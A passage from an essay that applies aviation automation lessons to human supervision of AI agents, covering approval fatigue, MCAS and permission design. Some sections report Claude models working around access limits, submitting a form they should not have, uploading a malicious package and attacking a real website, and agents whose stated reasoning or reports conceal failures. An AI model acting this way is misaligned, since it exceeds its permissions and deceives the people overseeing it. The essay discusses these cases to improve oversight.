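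Pilots get such practice because their airlines have simulators and a legal duty to train them. Many users of agents have no training. According to Breaking Defense, John Hawley, a US Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of the Patriot missile system, argued that a system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. In 2003, two of 11 Patriot launches shot down allied aircraft. By Hawley's standard, an agent that asks an untrained user for approval may be much less supervised than it appears.

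Practice in supervising agents would at least be cheap, because it doesn't require a flight simulator. A company can copy a software project, plant a fault in the agent's work and see whether its staff notice. It would have to repeat the exercise often, because agents change much faster than airliners do.

### Protect time for the higher loops

A surprised pilot may act before thinking. The European regulator EASA warns that people can abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* found that pilots with stronger startle responses processed information more slowly. Trainers have therefore designed short routines to make pilots pause and look at the whole situation before deciding what to do.

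Landman and colleagues tested a procedure with the mnemonic COOL, which stands for calm down, observe, outline the problem, and lead (make a plan and carry it out). Half of their 24 pilots learned it, and all 24 then flew four surprising scenarios alone. On average, the COOL pilots met 60 percent of the criteria for good decisions, compared with 34 percent for the others. But they met only 55 percent of the criteria for immediate handling of the aircraft, compared with 78 percent for the others. In one scenario, cargo slid towards the tail and pitched the nose up sharply. Of eight COOL pilots who had this problem and whose recordings survived, five began reading out their instruments before they had brought the nose back down.

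So the routine helped the higher loops but worsened tracking, which matters more when the aircraft is about to stall. Piras, Landman and colleagues (2023), in *Easy as ABC*, tested a simpler version, "aviate, breathe, check", which puts flying first. Pilots rated it more useful than COOL in the cargo scenario, but it had no significant effect on their performance. Getting pilots to use such methods is also difficult. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2019), in *Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method*, found that only seven of 38 pilots used one during an airline's regular simulator training.

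These routines need someone or something to keep the aircraft safe while a pilot thinks. On an airliner, the other pilot can do this. An agent's user is often alone, but can get the same protection by pausing the agent.

Users lose time more often to a stream of small decisions than to a sudden emergency. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users get so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Most of these decisions belong to the regulating loop. A user can answer 50 of them without asking whether the task still makes sense, much as some A330 crews in the simulator dealt with one short-term problem after another and never reconsidered where to land.

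Mitchell and colleagues propose, as one remedy, that the agent finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. That would also be a good time to ask the user whether the goal has changed. But a tired user can skim one large batch as carelessly as 50 small requests, and by then the agent has already made the changes. Batch review is therefore safest when the agent works on a copy.

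### How agents differ from aircraft

Boeing researchers counted about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes on a typical airliner. Designers specify what each mode does, regulators certify the system and airlines train crews to use it. There is no such list of the sequences of actions an AI agent might take. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this is by design, since agents are meant to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions. Testing can therefore cover only a sample of what an agent might do.

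Aviation does not always fit this description. The 737 MAX was certified, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the aircraft's safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to fly. The alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors also didn't work on about 80 percent of the MAX fleet. But investigators could reconstruct the rules that MCAS had followed. An agent may handle the same request differently the second time, and the user can't look up either approach in a manual.

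Agents also do much of the planning. A flight management system plans too, but within a route that the crew can compare with a chart. An agent may write the plan, carry it out and report on whether it worked. If it misunderstands the goal, all three can be wrong in the same way, so the user needs a check that does not come from the agent, such as a test written beforehand or a comparison with the original data.

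Unlike an autopilot, an agent can explain its actions. A user can ask why it deleted a file, while the crew of Flight 447 had to use a list of consequences to infer why the autopilot had disconnected. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that its reports may conceal failures. They also cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. An explanation is most useful when it points to something the user can check, such as a line in the log.

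An autopilot normally disconnects when it can no longer do its job, but an agent that reaches a limit may look for another way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes some cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and others in which it used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web tool. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. Still, they undermine the lesson about handovers, because an agent that gets around a limit never hands the work back, so someone has to enforce the important limits outside the model.

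In the other direction, people can pause much of an agent's work, try it on a copy or undo it. This suggests a rule for when an agent should ask. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, q the chance that the user would notice if asked, L the loss that nobody could undo, and c the cost of interrupting the user. Asking is worthwhile if

p × q × L > c

Suppose an interruption takes one minute and a user notices half of all errors (q = 0.5). If an edit has a 5 percent chance of being wrong and takes two minutes to reverse, asking first saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.05 minutes. That is less than the interruption takes, so the agent should not ask. Deleting a database might have only a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong but lose 10,000 minutes of work. Asking then saves an average of 5 minutes, so the agent should ask. These numbers are invented, but they show why permission settings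 should depend on what people can undo. Asking too often also makes each question less useful, because q falls as users get tired.

Some actions cannot be undone. In one case in Anthropic's report, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. A copy protects people only if it is properly isolated. In some of Anthropic's security tests, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

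### Automation that is wrong, strong and silent

Dekker and Woods call automation that acts on a false picture of the world "wrong, strong and silent". It is wrong because it does what would be right in some other situation, strong because it has the authority to act, and silent because it shows people too little of what it is doing. They trace the warning about such automation to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1950.

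The main example Dekker and Woods give is MCAS, which relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. When that sensor failed and falsely indicated a steep climb, MCAS responded as it should to a real one. It could stop after ten seconds, but it kept restarting five seconds later while the false reading continued. Dekker and Woods want developers of any system with this much authority to treat such misbehaviour as a leading risk in their safety analysis and testing.

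A sceptic could reply that MCAS was simply badly designed. Engineers have known for decades that a critical system should compare more than one sensor, and doing so would probably have prevented both accidents without any general theory of automation. Dekker and Woods anticipate this objection, arguing that similar failures keep occurring in fields such as financial trading and drug infusion, and that organisations treat each as an isolated mistake. That is a good reason to look for the pattern in advance. But the sceptic is right that the remedy may still be specific, such as a second sensor, and engineers cannot identify it from the general label alone.

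Anthropic's misconfigured tests look like a clear case of the same problem, but its follow-up casts doubt on the theory's implication that a model with a correct picture of the situation would have behaved properly. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. In some of the original incidents, by contrast, the models tried to stop the task. Agents therefore need accurate information, but that may not be enough.

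The word "silent" also describes agents less well. MCAS gave the pilots almost no information, while an agent can produce pages of reasoning, commands and results. Its user may miss the crucial line even when it is on the screen.

### Oversight that wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents damages the abilities that supervision requires. Users develop approval fatigue, and they become worse at judging the work because they do less of it themselves. This is Bainbridge's irony applied to agents, but they also describe a problem with no equivalent on the flight deck, where the autopilot does not learn from a pilot's failure to object. If developers train later models on users' approvals, including careless ones, the models may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that win approval, which makes careful checking even less likely.

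The best objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents, as people learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

The reply shows that supervising agents is harder than using a search engine, but not that it inevitably wears people down. Much of its evidence comes from related activities, such as writing essays with a language model, or from developers' descriptions of their own experience. In the study of 747 pilots, those who kept their minds on the flight did better at navigation, which suggests that the danger may lie mainly in passive supervision. If so, how people supervise matters more than how long they have done it.

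Several of Mitchell and colleagues' remedies are meant to keep supervision active. Users could write down their own view before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as "What would change your mind?" Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly work without AI. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them.

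Each of these has drawbacks. Extra questions add to the workload that causes approval fatigue, so designers would have to save them for important decisions. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance. But a planted error tests whether the check works, which a count of approvals cannot do.

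### A verdict on each lesson

| Lesson | Does it carry over? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Display the active mode and its changes | Yes, for permissions and the choice of model | Notices have to wait for a user who is away |
| Avoid indirect mode changes | Yes, in the software around the model | Lasting instructions have to become settings where possible |
| Hand work back with a diagnosis and a safe holding action | The holding action does, but the diagnosis only partly | Logs have to back up the agent's explanation, and limits need outside enforcement |
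| Practise surprises and manual skill | Yes for organisations, but hardly for people using agents on their own | Practice has to include planning and finding faults |
| Protect time for the higher loops | The aim does, but the cockpit routines mostly do not | Agents have to ask less often and pause more readily |

For an untrained user working alone, the most valuable measures are permissions that cannot expand automatically and a stop control that works outside the conversation. Both protect the user even when nobody is paying attention. Aviation could rely more on displays and training because the cockpit had two professionals, though even they often missed what the displays showed.
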